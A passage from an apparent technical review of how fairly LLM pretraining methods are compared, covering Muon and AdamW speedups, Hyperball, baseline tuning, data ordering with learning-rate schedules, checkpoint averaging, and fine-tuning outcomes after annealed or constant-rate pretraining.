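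In their benchmark, Wen and colleagues kept Muon's coefficient at 0.1 for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which was three times as wide as the smallest one. They had classed it as a setting that didn't need retuning. Their test for this allowed a setting to raise the loss by up to 0.0064, which is more than Muon's lead of 0.004 at 8× Chinchilla. If Muon's settings raised its loss by that much, its true speedup at 8× Chinchilla would be about 1.3. AdamW's settings could also have been slightly wrong, but they ran a full sweep only for AdamW at this size.

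Part of the disagreement also comes from training length. Qiu and colleagues tested scale at 1× Chinchilla. At that length, the losses in the 1.2-billion-parameter table imply a Muon speedup of about 1.2, so the two studies differ by less than the gap between 1.4 and 1.1. It is therefore not firmly established that the speedup declines with model size. Settling this would require sweeping learning rate and weight decay jointly for both optimizers at several billion parameters, in both short and long runs.

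### Hyperball, which overtakes late

Several of the researchers behind the first benchmark have since proposed a remedy for the shrinking gain. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, introduce Hyperball, a wrapper that can go around Adam, Muon or another optimizer. Let $u_t$ be the step the optimizer proposes, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, $R$ the initial length of the weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and $\mathcal{N}(X)$ the matrix $X$ rescaled to length one. The update is then

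$$W_{t+1} = R\,\mathcal{N}\big(W_t - \eta_t R\,\mathcal{N}(u_t)\big)$$

Weight decay affects many matrices mainly by shrinking their weights, so that a given step turns them further. Hyperball drops weight decay for these matrices and sets the turning angle directly through the learning rate. It takes a step of length $\eta_t R$ and then rescales the weights to their original length.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 1.1 times as fast. The advantage of Muon with Hyperball grew between 1× and 8× Chinchilla. Hyperball was slightly worse than weight decay early in training and overtook it only as the learning rate fell, so researchers who compared unannealed checkpoints could have rejected Hyperball.

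Weight decay suggests one hypothesis for why this happens. In the first benchmark, the weights of ordinary runs shrank as the learning rate fell, so the turning angle fell more slowly than the nominal rate. Hyperball keeps the weights at a fixed length, so the angle falls in proportion to the rate. Its runs may therefore have more noise left to remove and anneal more fully.

There is less evidence beyond 1.2 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Muon run with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW run after 159 billion tokens, about 1× Chinchilla, but the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. In the 300-million-parameter example above, two changes to AdamW's settings lowered the loss by nearly as much.

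On a public benchmark that counts training steps for a fixed small model, Hyperball cut Adam's total from 5,625 to 4,875 and reached a slightly lower loss. Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and the final losses were almost the same. If Hyperball mainly corrects a problem that grows with scale, a small benchmark should show little gain for Muon.

Annealing does not cause all late reversals. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, applied weight decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44 per cent of training and then switched it off. At that point the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without weight decay. The loss of the run with temporary weight decay fell below the other's after 73 per cent of training and finished 0.0275 lower. The learning rate didn't start to fall until 90 per cent, so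 annealing can't have caused the reversal.

The temporary decay had left the weights much smaller, so later steps were larger relative to the weights and changed their direction more. When Arefin and colleagues copied only these larger relative steps into a 162-million-parameter model with fixed weight lengths, the improvement was about as large as in the original runs at that scale.

### How much of a gain survives tuning

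Using the same setting for both arms can favour a new method even when both use the same basic optimizer. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured this for a change to Muon's weight decay. Ordinary Muon keeps the decay coefficient constant, while the modified version lowers it along with the learning rate. Because both arms are forms of Muon, the study doesn't test whether Muon beats AdamW.

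Xin first gave both arms the same learning rate and weight decay. For a model with 1.9 million active parameters (those it uses for each token), the modified version's loss was 0.035 bits per byte lower, equivalent to a 1.52x speedup. But the shared weight decay was too strong for both arms, and it harmed the modified version less because that version applied only 73 per cent as much decay over the run.

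Jointly tuning learning rate and weight decay for each arm reduced the gap to 0.0026 bits per byte (a speedup of 1.03x), which is 7 per cent of the original gap. The remaining gap is small but seems real, since the modified version did better with all four random seeds.

When Xin repeated the comparison at larger sizes, the trend was less discouraging. To keep the comparison consistent, Xin tuned only the weight decay at each size and kept the learning rate fixed.

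| Active parameters | Gap at shared settings | Gap after tuning | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The share of the gap that survived tuning doubled partly because the gap at shared settings shrank; the gap after tuning grew by only about 40 per cent. The two larger sizes had one seed per setting, and at 15 million parameters the estimated best weight decay for both arms lay outside the range Xin tested. Results from such tiny models are weak evidence of the size of the gain in a large one, but they show that a single shared setting can exaggerate a gap more than tenfold, even with complete training runs in both arms.

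The best weight decay also changed with model size, at different rates for the two arms. Setting it for the largest model by extrapolating from the two smaller sizes raised loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for one arm and 0.0020 for the other. Researchers who tune carefully at small scale and extrapolate can therefore introduce an error that is a sizeable fraction of the gain they want to measure.

### Equal data and equal time

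Token speedups don't account for the compute each step takes, which can determine which optimizer is better. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. They chose each optimizer's settings from 23 candidates and then trained with five random seeds.

With equal data, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons. Its final test loss was 4.8 per cent lower on the language model with 17.7 million parameters and 7.0 per cent lower on the one with 33.6 million. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language, by 3.6 per cent on the smaller model and 0.7 per cent on the larger. The 0.7 per cent difference was small enough to be due to chance.

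Muon lost to AdamW on training time because this implementation was slow on a single GPU. It processed language data at only 38 to 47 per cent of AdamW's speed, and optimizer steps took more than half of its training time. Each training step used only 4,096 tokens, so there was little other computation relative to the optimizer's work. The timing result doesn't apply to large training runs, where good implementations can keep the overhead below the 10 per cent mentioned earlier.

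The equal-time comparison probably also has the schedule error that Kaddour and colleagues described. Both optimizers followed a cosine schedule planned for 5,000 steps. When AdamW finished, Muon would have been less than halfway through, with its learning rate at about 76 per cent of its peak on the smaller model and 63 per cent on the larger. A Muon run planned for the shorter time would have annealed fully, which could plausibly have erased AdamW's 0.7 per cent lead, though perhaps not its 3.6 per cent lead.

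The equal-data result comes from language models trained on about 20 million tokens, roughly 0.03× to 0.06× the Chinchilla-optimal amount, where the advantage of matrix-based methods may be unusually large. Akhtar and colleagues also selected settings by the average loss over 1,000-step trial runs, which favors fast early progress over a low final loss.

In their tuning results, a developer who could try only one randomly chosen candidate would face an expected penalty, relative to the best candidate, of 13.7 per cent with Muon and 7.5 per cent with AdamW. With ten candidates, both penalties fell below 1 per cent. Developers can therefore realize Muon's advantage more easily when they have a tuning budget or reliable settings to copy.

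### What adoption by large models shows

Some very large models are now trained with Muon. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, which was trained with a variant called MuonClip. Qiu and colleagues describe Kimi K2 as a trillion-parameter model. Xin names Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was trained with Muon for most weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters.

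These models show that Muon can remain stable at very large scale and that their developers consider its overhead acceptable. They don't show how large the speedup is, because measuring it would require training a second model of the same size with well-tuned AdamW. Developers may also choose Muon because it uses less memory or tolerates large batches.

Working well with large batches could give an optimizer a substantial advantage that speedups measured in tokens don't reflect. With larger batches, a run needs fewer steps and more chips can work in parallel, so training takes less time. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA compared optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon and Soap kept their efficiency while AdamW's results deteriorated.

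The NVIDIA study sets the optimizers' learning rates by matching the typical size of their updates instead of sweeping each one separately. Separate sweeps are impractical at this scale, but matching can leave one optimizer poorly tuned. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW did better with higher learning rates than those the Kimi team had chosen by the same kind of matching. The NVIDIA results are good evidence that Muon and Soap help in training with very large batches, but weaker evidence for a particular speedup when every optimizer can use its own best settings.

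### Claimed and surviving gains

The table gives speedups in tokens or compute.

| Change | Claimed speedup | Speedup under fairer comparison | Source of the fairer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia instead of AdamW | 2 | About 1 below 0.5 billion parameters | Wen and colleagues |
| Mars or Cautious instead of AdamW | 2 | Below 1.2 on average | Wen and colleagues |
| Soap instead of AdamW | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 300 to 520 million parameters, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion | Wen and colleagues |
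| Muon instead of AdamW | 2 | About 1.3 up to 520 million parameters, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion | Wen and colleagues |
| Muon instead of AdamW, with settings scaled by width | 2 | About 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters, at 1× Chinchilla only | Qiu and colleagues |
| Muon with Hyperball instead of AdamW | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 1.2 billion parameters, measured by its developers | Wen, Dang and colleagues |
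| Muon with scaled instead of constant weight decay | 1.52 at shared settings | 1.03 at 1.9 million active parameters | Xin |

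## Gains from efficient training methods, data ordering and weight averaging

Annealed comparisons shrank the claimed speedups of new optimizers, though some gains remained. Researchers have also claimed efficiency gains from training steps that use less compute, from sorting the training data and from averaging a model's weights. The lower-compute steps helped mainly in very short runs when compared with fully annealed baselines. Sorting the data can produce gains that a standard annealing schedule hides and a different schedule reveals. Weight averaging has much the same effect as annealing, so most of its apparent benefit disappears once the baseline is annealed. These studies measured loss and performance on general benchmarks, but not safety behaviour.

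### Cheaper steps and selected examples

Kaddour and colleagues retested six methods whose developers had promised faster training. Two change the network as it trains. Layer stacking starts with a shallow model, so the early steps take less compute, and then doubles its depth by copying the trained layers. Layer dropping skips layers at random, more often later in training and deeper in the network.

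Two other methods choose the training examples. Selective backprop favours examples with a high loss. RHO loss also uses a small reference model trained on held-out text, and picks the examples on which the main model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. This should avoid mislabelled or very noisy text, on which both models have a high loss. The last two methods are the optimizers Lion and Sophia.

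Layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia were the four methods whose original papers used a partly annealed baseline. For the retest, Kaddour and colleagues gave every method 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single GPU and scheduled the learning-rate decay by elapsed time. They trained two small models, each with three random seeds. BERT, with 120 million parameters, is trained to fill in masked words, and T5-Base is trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The table shows T5's scores on Super-Natural-Instructions, a collection of written tasks, after fine-tuning.

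| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

With six hours of training, layer stacking beat the baseline by 4.7 points and scored higher than the baseline did after 12 hours. Its score hardly changed with more training, while the baseline kept improving and led by 0.6 points at 24 hours. Every run had finished its decay, so the early lead is real for anyone who has only six hours. Steps that take less compute are most valuable when the budget is too short for the full model to take enough steps. In training loss, layer stacking was still slightly ahead at 24 hours on both models, but the gap had almost closed.

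The BERT results are slightly more favorable to layer stacking. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, layer stacking scored 79.4 after 24 hours, compared with 78.3 for the baseline. Kaddour and colleagues count this as no improvement because the baseline's standard deviation across seeds was 1.1, but three seeds are too few to rule out a small gain.

Selecting examples did not help at any training budget. After 24 hours, BERT's validation loss was 2.10 for the baseline, 2.16 for RHO loss and 2.18 for selective backprop. This is partly because scoring candidates takes time, which made training about 1.7 times as long with selective backprop and 5.3 times as long with RHO loss. But when Kaddour and colleagues ignored that time and gave every method the same number of updates, selective backprop had a slightly higher loss than the baseline (2.23 against 2.21). RHO loss reached 2.19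 but scored 0.6 points below the baseline on GLUE. Sophia also showed no speedup on BERT, even when they excluded the time spent estimating curvature.

These tests show that the gains do not appear against an annealed baseline in small, short runs. They don't show that a lack of annealing caused the gains originally reported, because Kaddour and colleagues did not rerun the original experiments with only the schedule corrected. The optimizer results are the least reliable. Lion's average GLUE score after six hours was 62.0 with a standard deviation of 13.7, which suggests unstable training more than a slow optimizer. The later optimizer benchmarks are a better guide to Lion and Sophia, and they also showed no twofold speedup.

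Some later studies, such as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, avoid the problem by annealing every arm.

### Putting the best data last

Showing models the best text last seems sensible because they tend to forget what they learned early in training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the learning-rate schedule is why earlier experiments with sorted data found little benefit.

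The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. They either sorted the documents by a quality score from a small classifier or shuffled them. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Schedule | Random order | Best text last | Best text first | Gain from best last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 | +1.57 |
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 | +0.60 |
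| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 | – | −0.22 |

Sorting the data raised the score by 1.6 points at a constant learning rate, but most or all of that gain disappeared under decay. Even with that gain, the sorted constant-rate model scored 1.2 points below the annealed model trained in random order.

This happens because the learning rate, which scales every update, also weights the text in each batch. At a constant rate, the last tenth of the text receives a tenth of the total weight. It receives 2.8 per cent under WSD with a linear cooldown to zero over the last fifth of training, and only 0.16 per cent under cosine decay to zero. Under decay, sorting the data therefore puts the best text last, when the model can learn least from it. Luo, Sun and colleagues varied the length of the decay and the final learning rate, and found that the longer or deeper the decay, the less sorting improved validation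 loss.

Their validation set may exaggerate the advantage of sorting at a constant learning rate, because it consists of the highest-scoring documents from a separate part of the corpus and so resembles the text that the sorted model saw last. When the researchers sorted by a different quality score, the sorted model ended with a higher validation loss than the shuffled model even at a constant rate. The benchmark scores are less susceptible to this problem, and they show the same interaction between sorting and the learning-rate schedule.

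Learning-rate decay removes noise but also reduces the effect of the best data when that data comes last, so Luo, Sun and colleagues looked for a compromise. The best final learning rate was close to zero with random ordering and about a third of the peak with sorted data. They then averaged the weights of the last six checkpoints to remove some of the noise left by the milder decay. According to the paper's abstract, the combination of sorted data, milder decay and weight averaging raised the average benchmark score by 1.64 per cent over random order with standard decay. The body of the paper gives 1.68, apparently in percentage points, for an experiment in which 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text came before 5 billion tokens of better text.

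That gain is the best result from a sweep over final learning rates, and the gains in other experiments were mostly smaller. In the main setting, sorting with a constant learning rate and averaging beat the strongest standard baseline by only 0.39 points. On a less filtered corpus, the same combination gained 1.06 points, but only 0.42 with mild decay instead of a constant rate. The benefit seems real, but its size and the best way to obtain it are uncertain.

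A comparison can therefore be unfair even when both arms are fully annealed. Decaying the learning rate to nearly zero was close to the best schedule for shuffled text but a poor one for sorted text, so using it for both arms hid the gain that sorting could achieve. Comparing constant-rate checkpoints exaggerated that gain. A fair test tunes the schedule separately for each data order and compares the finished models.

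*Puro-2B*, a report by an overlapping group of researchers, tests the idea in a much longer run. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and estimated how many times as much compute a run with shuffled data and ordinary decay would need to match its average score on 15 benchmarks. Sorting the data in the second phase of training gave a factor of 1.65 with ordinary decay. Holding the learning rate constant near the end and averaging six checkpoints raised this to 2.40. Both estimates depend on a curve fitted to runs with shuffled data that used less compute. No run used more than 1.4 trillion tokens, so the researchers had to extend the curve to more than twice the compute of any run they had made. The factor of 1.65 is also hard to reconcile with the smaller experiment, in which sorting gained nothing under WSD.

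### When to start the decay

Developers rarely sort a whole corpus, but they often add a smaller set of high-quality text near the end of pretraining, in a stage called mid-training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines when to add that text. Its main experiments started with a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10, 25 or 48 per cent were mathematical text. Within each comparison, every arm used the same amount of mathematical text, but one saved it all for the end while others introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

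Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout those 21 billion tokens, but saving it for the end was better when the rate was constant. The ranking reversed in this way at all three budgets and also in mixture-of-experts models. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion about mixing, depending on the schedule they chose.

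The researchers then kept each data order fixed and varied the start of the decay. In all 19 sweeps, the best schedule kept the learning rate high when the mathematics stage began and lowered it only during the last 10 to 40 per cent of that stage. For example, when 2.1 billion tokens of mathematics were saved for the end, the best decay for the 630-million-parameter model covered about the last 0.8 billion tokens. This schedule lets the model take large steps on the new text and removes the noise afterwards.

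Starting the learning-rate decay when the mathematical data was introduced was less reliable. Compared with a constant rate, it did better in the 630-million-parameter model but worse in the three main mixture-of-experts settings. These rankings use the loss on mathematical text. A developer who also cares about other abilities might prefer a longer decay, because saving the mathematical data for the end generally raised the loss on web text.

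The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. Its developers raised the share of curated text over the last 10 per cent of training. With WSD, this gave the best average score of their four configurations, 38.10. With a cosine schedule, whose learning rate was already low by then, the curated text lowered the score slightly. The developers suggest that the model needs time to adapt to the new text and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too small for that.

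Good data is sometimes better placed before the last part of training, even setting aside forgetting. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) introduces a way to find a better place. The researchers measure the finished model's loss on each training batch and plot the losses in training order. A dip in the curve marks the text that had the strongest lasting effect on the model. When the learning rate drops in steps, the lowest point can come well before the end. They then trained separate models with the same high-quality text in different tenths of the run, and validation loss was best when the text was placed where the curve was lowest.

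AdamW's weight decay helps explain why text has a best position in training. Bergsma and colleagues describe the weights under AdamW as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates fade. The influence of text near the start has time to fade, and text at the very end contributes little if the learning rate is close to zero. Research on re-evaluation curves found that, under AdamW, the time over which updates fade governs the curve's shape, so developers can predict the best position before training.

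By the same reasoning, a test that adds safety data late in pretraining under only one schedule could understate or overstate the effect the data can have, though none of these experiments included safety data.

### Averaging weights instead of annealing

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how closely averaging a run's checkpoints imitates annealing. Let $\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_k$ be successive checkpoints and $u_i$ the total change in the weights between $\theta_{i-1}$ and $\theta_i$. An average with non-negative weights $c_j$ that sum to one can then be written as

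$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\theta_j = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i u_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j$$

Each $w_i$ is the share of an update that remains in the average. Later updates appear in fewer checkpoints, so they count for less, as they would under a falling learning rate. An equal average of five checkpoints weights the four updates between them at 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent, which imitates a linear decay. The imitation is imperfect because a run with a real decay would have followed a different path, with different gradients.

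In the benchmark results of Luo, Sun and colleagues, whether weight averaging looks like an improvement depends on the baseline. Their model trained on shuffled data with a constant learning rate scored 47.80, and averaging its last six checkpoints raised the score to 49.94. The model trained with WSD, which anneals the learning rate, scored 50.56 without averaging. Averaging therefore provided about three quarters of the gain from annealing, so its 2.1 points over the constant-rate model should not count as an improvement on normal training.

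In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested weight averaging on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods with carefully tuned baselines. The tasks include image classification, speech recognition and translation, but not language-model pretraining. With averaging, training reached each task's target score in 78 per cent as many steps on average, and total compute fell by about 15 per cent, from 636 GPU-hours to between 540 and 548.

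This saving depends on stopping as soon as the model reaches the target. The averaged checkpoints performed about as well as models from runs with shorter decay schedules, so a baseline planned for the right length would probably have saved a similar amount. Averaging is still useful in practice because a developer doesn't need to know the right length in advance.

Averaging added little by the end of a full learning-rate schedule. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping trained a speech-recognition model with no decay, with decay to half the peak learning rate and with decay to zero. Averaging helped substantially in the first two cases, but after decay to zero the averaged and ordinary models performed nearly the same. Across all seven tasks, averaging on top of annealing gave equal or slightly better scores, such as a loss of 0.1235 instead of 0.1237 in predicting clicks on advertisements. Averaging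 without decay did worse than annealing on every task except medical image reconstruction, where the results were noisy.

### Why WSM beat a decayed baseline

Tian and colleagues nevertheless report that merging checkpoints from a constant-rate run can beat annealing. They call their method warmup-stable and merge (WSM). They started from a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active, which they had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then trained two branches on high-quality text for another 400 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate throughout one branch, and in the other they kept it constant and averaged the recent checkpoints.

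| Benchmark category | Decay (WSD) | Merging (WSM) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.06 | 70.22 |
| Language understanding | 67.78 | 68.67 |
| Mathematics | 57.49 | 58.81 |
| Code | 64.88 | 65.58 |
| Professional knowledge | 53.46 | 56.04 |
| Overall | 62.67 | 63.95 |

The larger gains in the paper's abstract are relative changes. The 3.5 per cent improvement on MATH, a set of competition problems, is a rise in score from 48.3 to 50.0.

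The comparison is well matched in several ways. Both branches started from the same checkpoint, trained on the same number of additional tokens and used high-quality text. The baseline's decay followed a square-root shape that had done best in a preliminary test. The merged model led in all five categories, so chance is unlikely to explain all of its lead. It was still ahead after identical fine-tuning, by 64.07 to 62.90.

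The way Tian and colleagues chose the final checkpoints probably favoured merging. For each method, they report the checkpoint with the highest average score on the same benchmarks they use for the comparison. They could choose among merged models with several window lengths, but had only one series of checkpoints from the decaying branch, most of them not yet fully annealed. Merging therefore had more chances to produce a high score by luck.

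The merged model scored better on the benchmarks but had a higher language-modelling loss, 0.697 compared with 0.675 for the decayed model. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign of better generalization. It could also mean that the two branches learned somewhat different things from the last 400 billion tokens, and that the benchmarks happened to favour what the constant-rate branch learned.

The high-quality text seems to be essential to the result. Tian and colleagues also compared merging with a real decay over 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, at several earlier points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens into training, and the two gave very similar scores. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *WSM* accordingly qualifies the claim with the phrase "with the high-quality annealing data". Li, Ma and colleagues, at ByteDance, also found that merging constant-rate checkpoints improves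 them and predicts how the model will behave after annealing.

The most likely explanation is therefore the one from the experiments on data ordering. The baseline's learning rate began to fall as soon as training reached the good text, so the model took smaller and smaller steps on it. This timing did worse than a constant rate in the mixture-of-experts models of *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*. The merged branch took full-sized steps throughout. Tian and colleagues saved its checkpoints every 25 billion tokens, so averaging the last four would imitate a decay over roughly the last 100 billion tokens. The experiment may thus have compared a late decay with an early one as much as it compared merging with annealing.

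Tian and colleagues found no additional gain from merging checkpoints within a decay or from decaying a merged model. But their main comparison lacks a baseline that trains on the good text at the full learning rate for about 300 billion tokens and then anneals over the last 100 billion. If that baseline matched the merged model on benchmarks not used to choose the checkpoints, the merged model's advantage would be due to the timing of the decay. If the merged model still scored higher, merging would have a benefit that annealing does not provide.

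## Comparing models after fine-tuning instead of at the end of pretraining

Most users never see a model straight after pretraining. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example instructions with good answers, and often add reinforcement learning. The arm with the lower pretraining loss may not give the better model after these steps. This is a more serious objection to annealing every arm than the extra compute, and in one study the models that skipped annealing performed better after fine-tuning. The studies below measured loss and general benchmarks, not refusals or hazardous knowledge.

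### Pretraining without decay

In *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on seven learning rate schedules. One held the rate constant after warmup. The other six were WSD, linear and cosine schedules, each with one version that decayed to zero and one that decayed to a tenth of the peak.

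They then fine-tuned every model for one epoch on the same collection of instructions. For each model, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers. The table compares the constant rate with the decaying schedule that did best on each measure. The score is the average of AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

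| Model | Pretraining loss, constant rate | Pretraining loss, best decay | Score after fine-tuning, constant rate | Score after fine-tuning, best decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.431 | 2.360 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion | 2.119 | 1.992 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

The constant-rate models finished slightly ahead despite much higher pretraining losses. The same happened with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, where the constant-rate version scored 50.4 and the other scored 49.7.

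These leads are small, and the paper gives one result per schedule, without repeated runs. The leads also depend on the test. On MMLU, WSD with decay to zero beat the constant rate at both model sizes, by 0.8 and 1.0 points.

Yano and colleagues also added a mid-training stage on higher-quality text before fine-tuning. Two of their 8-billion-parameter models had a constant learning rate throughout pretraining and differed only in whether the rate fell during mid-training. After fine-tuning, the model without any decay averaged 44.7 on seven tests, and the annealed model averaged 42.2. All of this lead came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the model without decay scored 54.7 and the annealed model 34.5. On the other six tests the annealed model was ahead by half a point on average, and on AlpacaEval by 4.5 points.

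The peak learning rate may also have favoured the constant schedule. Every run used a peak of 0.0003, but in the OpenEuroLLM experiments the best rate for annealed models was up to four times the best rate for unannealed ones. The shared peak could easily have been too low for the decaying schedules.

Fine-tuning lowered the learning rate to zero in every arm, so even if one accepts the result, it doesn't show that unannealed models are better. In the two-stage experiment, the constant-rate model at both sizes did best with a fine-tuning rate of 0.0003, the same as its pretraining rate, while eleven of the twelve decayed models did best with a lower one. So for the constant-rate models, fine-tuning worked rather like a cooldown on instruction data, and the experiment compared annealing once, at the end, with annealing twice. This resembles the finding on data ordering that a model learns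 more from good late data if the learning rate is still high when it sees that data.

### Sharpness as an explanation

Yano and colleagues attribute the result to sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises around the model's parameters. Suppose fine-tuning changes the parameters $\theta$ by $\Delta$. At the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so the pretraining loss rises by approximately

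$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\kappa$ the curvature in the direction of the change. For a move of a given length, a model in a narrow valley therefore forgets more than one in a wide valley. Since curvature tends to rise during the decay, annealing could lower the loss and make the model more fragile at the same time.

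In the 1-billion-parameter models, average curvature was two to three times higher after decay than after a constant rate. Across the seven schedules, curvature and fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.71. With only seven models, chance would produce a correlation this strong roughly 7 per cent of the time. The schedules also differ in more than curvature.

A better test changes the curvature deliberately. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This steers training towards parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

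Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and recorded its loss on the fine-tuning task and on pretraining text. The best attainable combinations of the two losses form a *learning–forgetting frontier*. Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing single fine-tuned models, because one learning rate may suit one model and not the other.

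Two 60-million-parameter models were pretrained on 192 billion tokens, one with AdamW and one with SAM, and then fine-tuned on computer code. At the same loss on code, fine-tuning had raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and by 0.1 for the SAM model. Before fine-tuning, SAM's pretraining losses were similar to AdamW's or slightly worse. SAM also forgot less when the two base models had equal pretraining losses, so worse pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference. Both methods used cosine decay.

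Watts and colleagues then varied the schedule. When WSD decayed the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, a cooldown over 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a cooldown over 5 per cent gave the best frontier. Higher peak learning rates also improved the frontier, even where they raised the pretraining loss. These results agree in direction with Yano and colleagues' finding, but they don't show that skipping the cooldown would be better still, since 5 per cent was the shortest cooldown tried.

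The larger experiment suggests that developers can keep annealing and still get a model that loses less performance when fine-tuned. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate linearly, once with the usual optimizer and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model was slightly worse on general benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning on two mathematics collections and one instruction collection, it lost 22 to 35 per cent less of its benchmark performance than the other model did. Fine-tuning on music data showed no such benefit, and the researchers don't know why. SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but using it only for the last tenth of a run, as in one of the smaller experiments, adds only about 10 per cent to the total.

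It is less clear how much of the forgetting is due to curvature. In the code experiments, both SAM and higher peak learning rates lowered the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, but the formula above usually predicted more forgetting than Watts and colleagues observed. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite error in smaller models, where large changes to the parameters raised the loss well above what the formula predicted. So curvature measured before fine-tuning is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace fine-tuning the model and measuring how much it forgets.

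### Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning

An optimizer can perform better in a fair comparison of annealed pretraining runs and still be the worse choice for a model that developers will fine-tune. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon or AdamW on a WSD schedule. They then used about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, general instructions and music to measure each model's learning–forgetting frontier.

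When the researchers tuned each optimizer for pretraining loss, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at every data budget. With 60 million parameters and 2.4 billion training tokens (2× Chinchilla), Muon also had the better frontier on a set of math questions. In longer runs, up to 38.4 billion tokens, AdamW had the better frontier despite its higher pretraining loss.

AdamW overtook Muon earlier in larger models. On the mathematical questions, it did so at 320 tokens per parameter (16× Chinchilla) with 30 million parameters, and at 10 tokens per parameter (0.5× Chinchilla) with 600 million. The exact values differed between fine-tuning datasets, but the trend was the same.

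This result might have been an artefact of choosing the settings by pretraining loss, since Watts and colleagues found that the best peak learning rate in pretraining is higher for a model that will be fine-tuned than for the base model alone. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, choosing each optimizer's pretraining settings by the frontier instead. AdamW still overtook Muon as the data grew.

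Li and colleagues suggest that two trends combine to produce the crossover. At 40 tokens per parameter, as models grew, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank and the extra forgetting in Muon models increased. Wen and colleagues also found a shrinking lead in their benchmark, although Qiu and colleagues attribute it to poorly scaled settings. If better scaling preserved Muon's lead, the crossover might come later than Li and colleagues found.

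To explain the forgetting, they look at the model's outputs and not at curvature. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the *margin-to-spread ratio* measures how clearly the correct token stands out:

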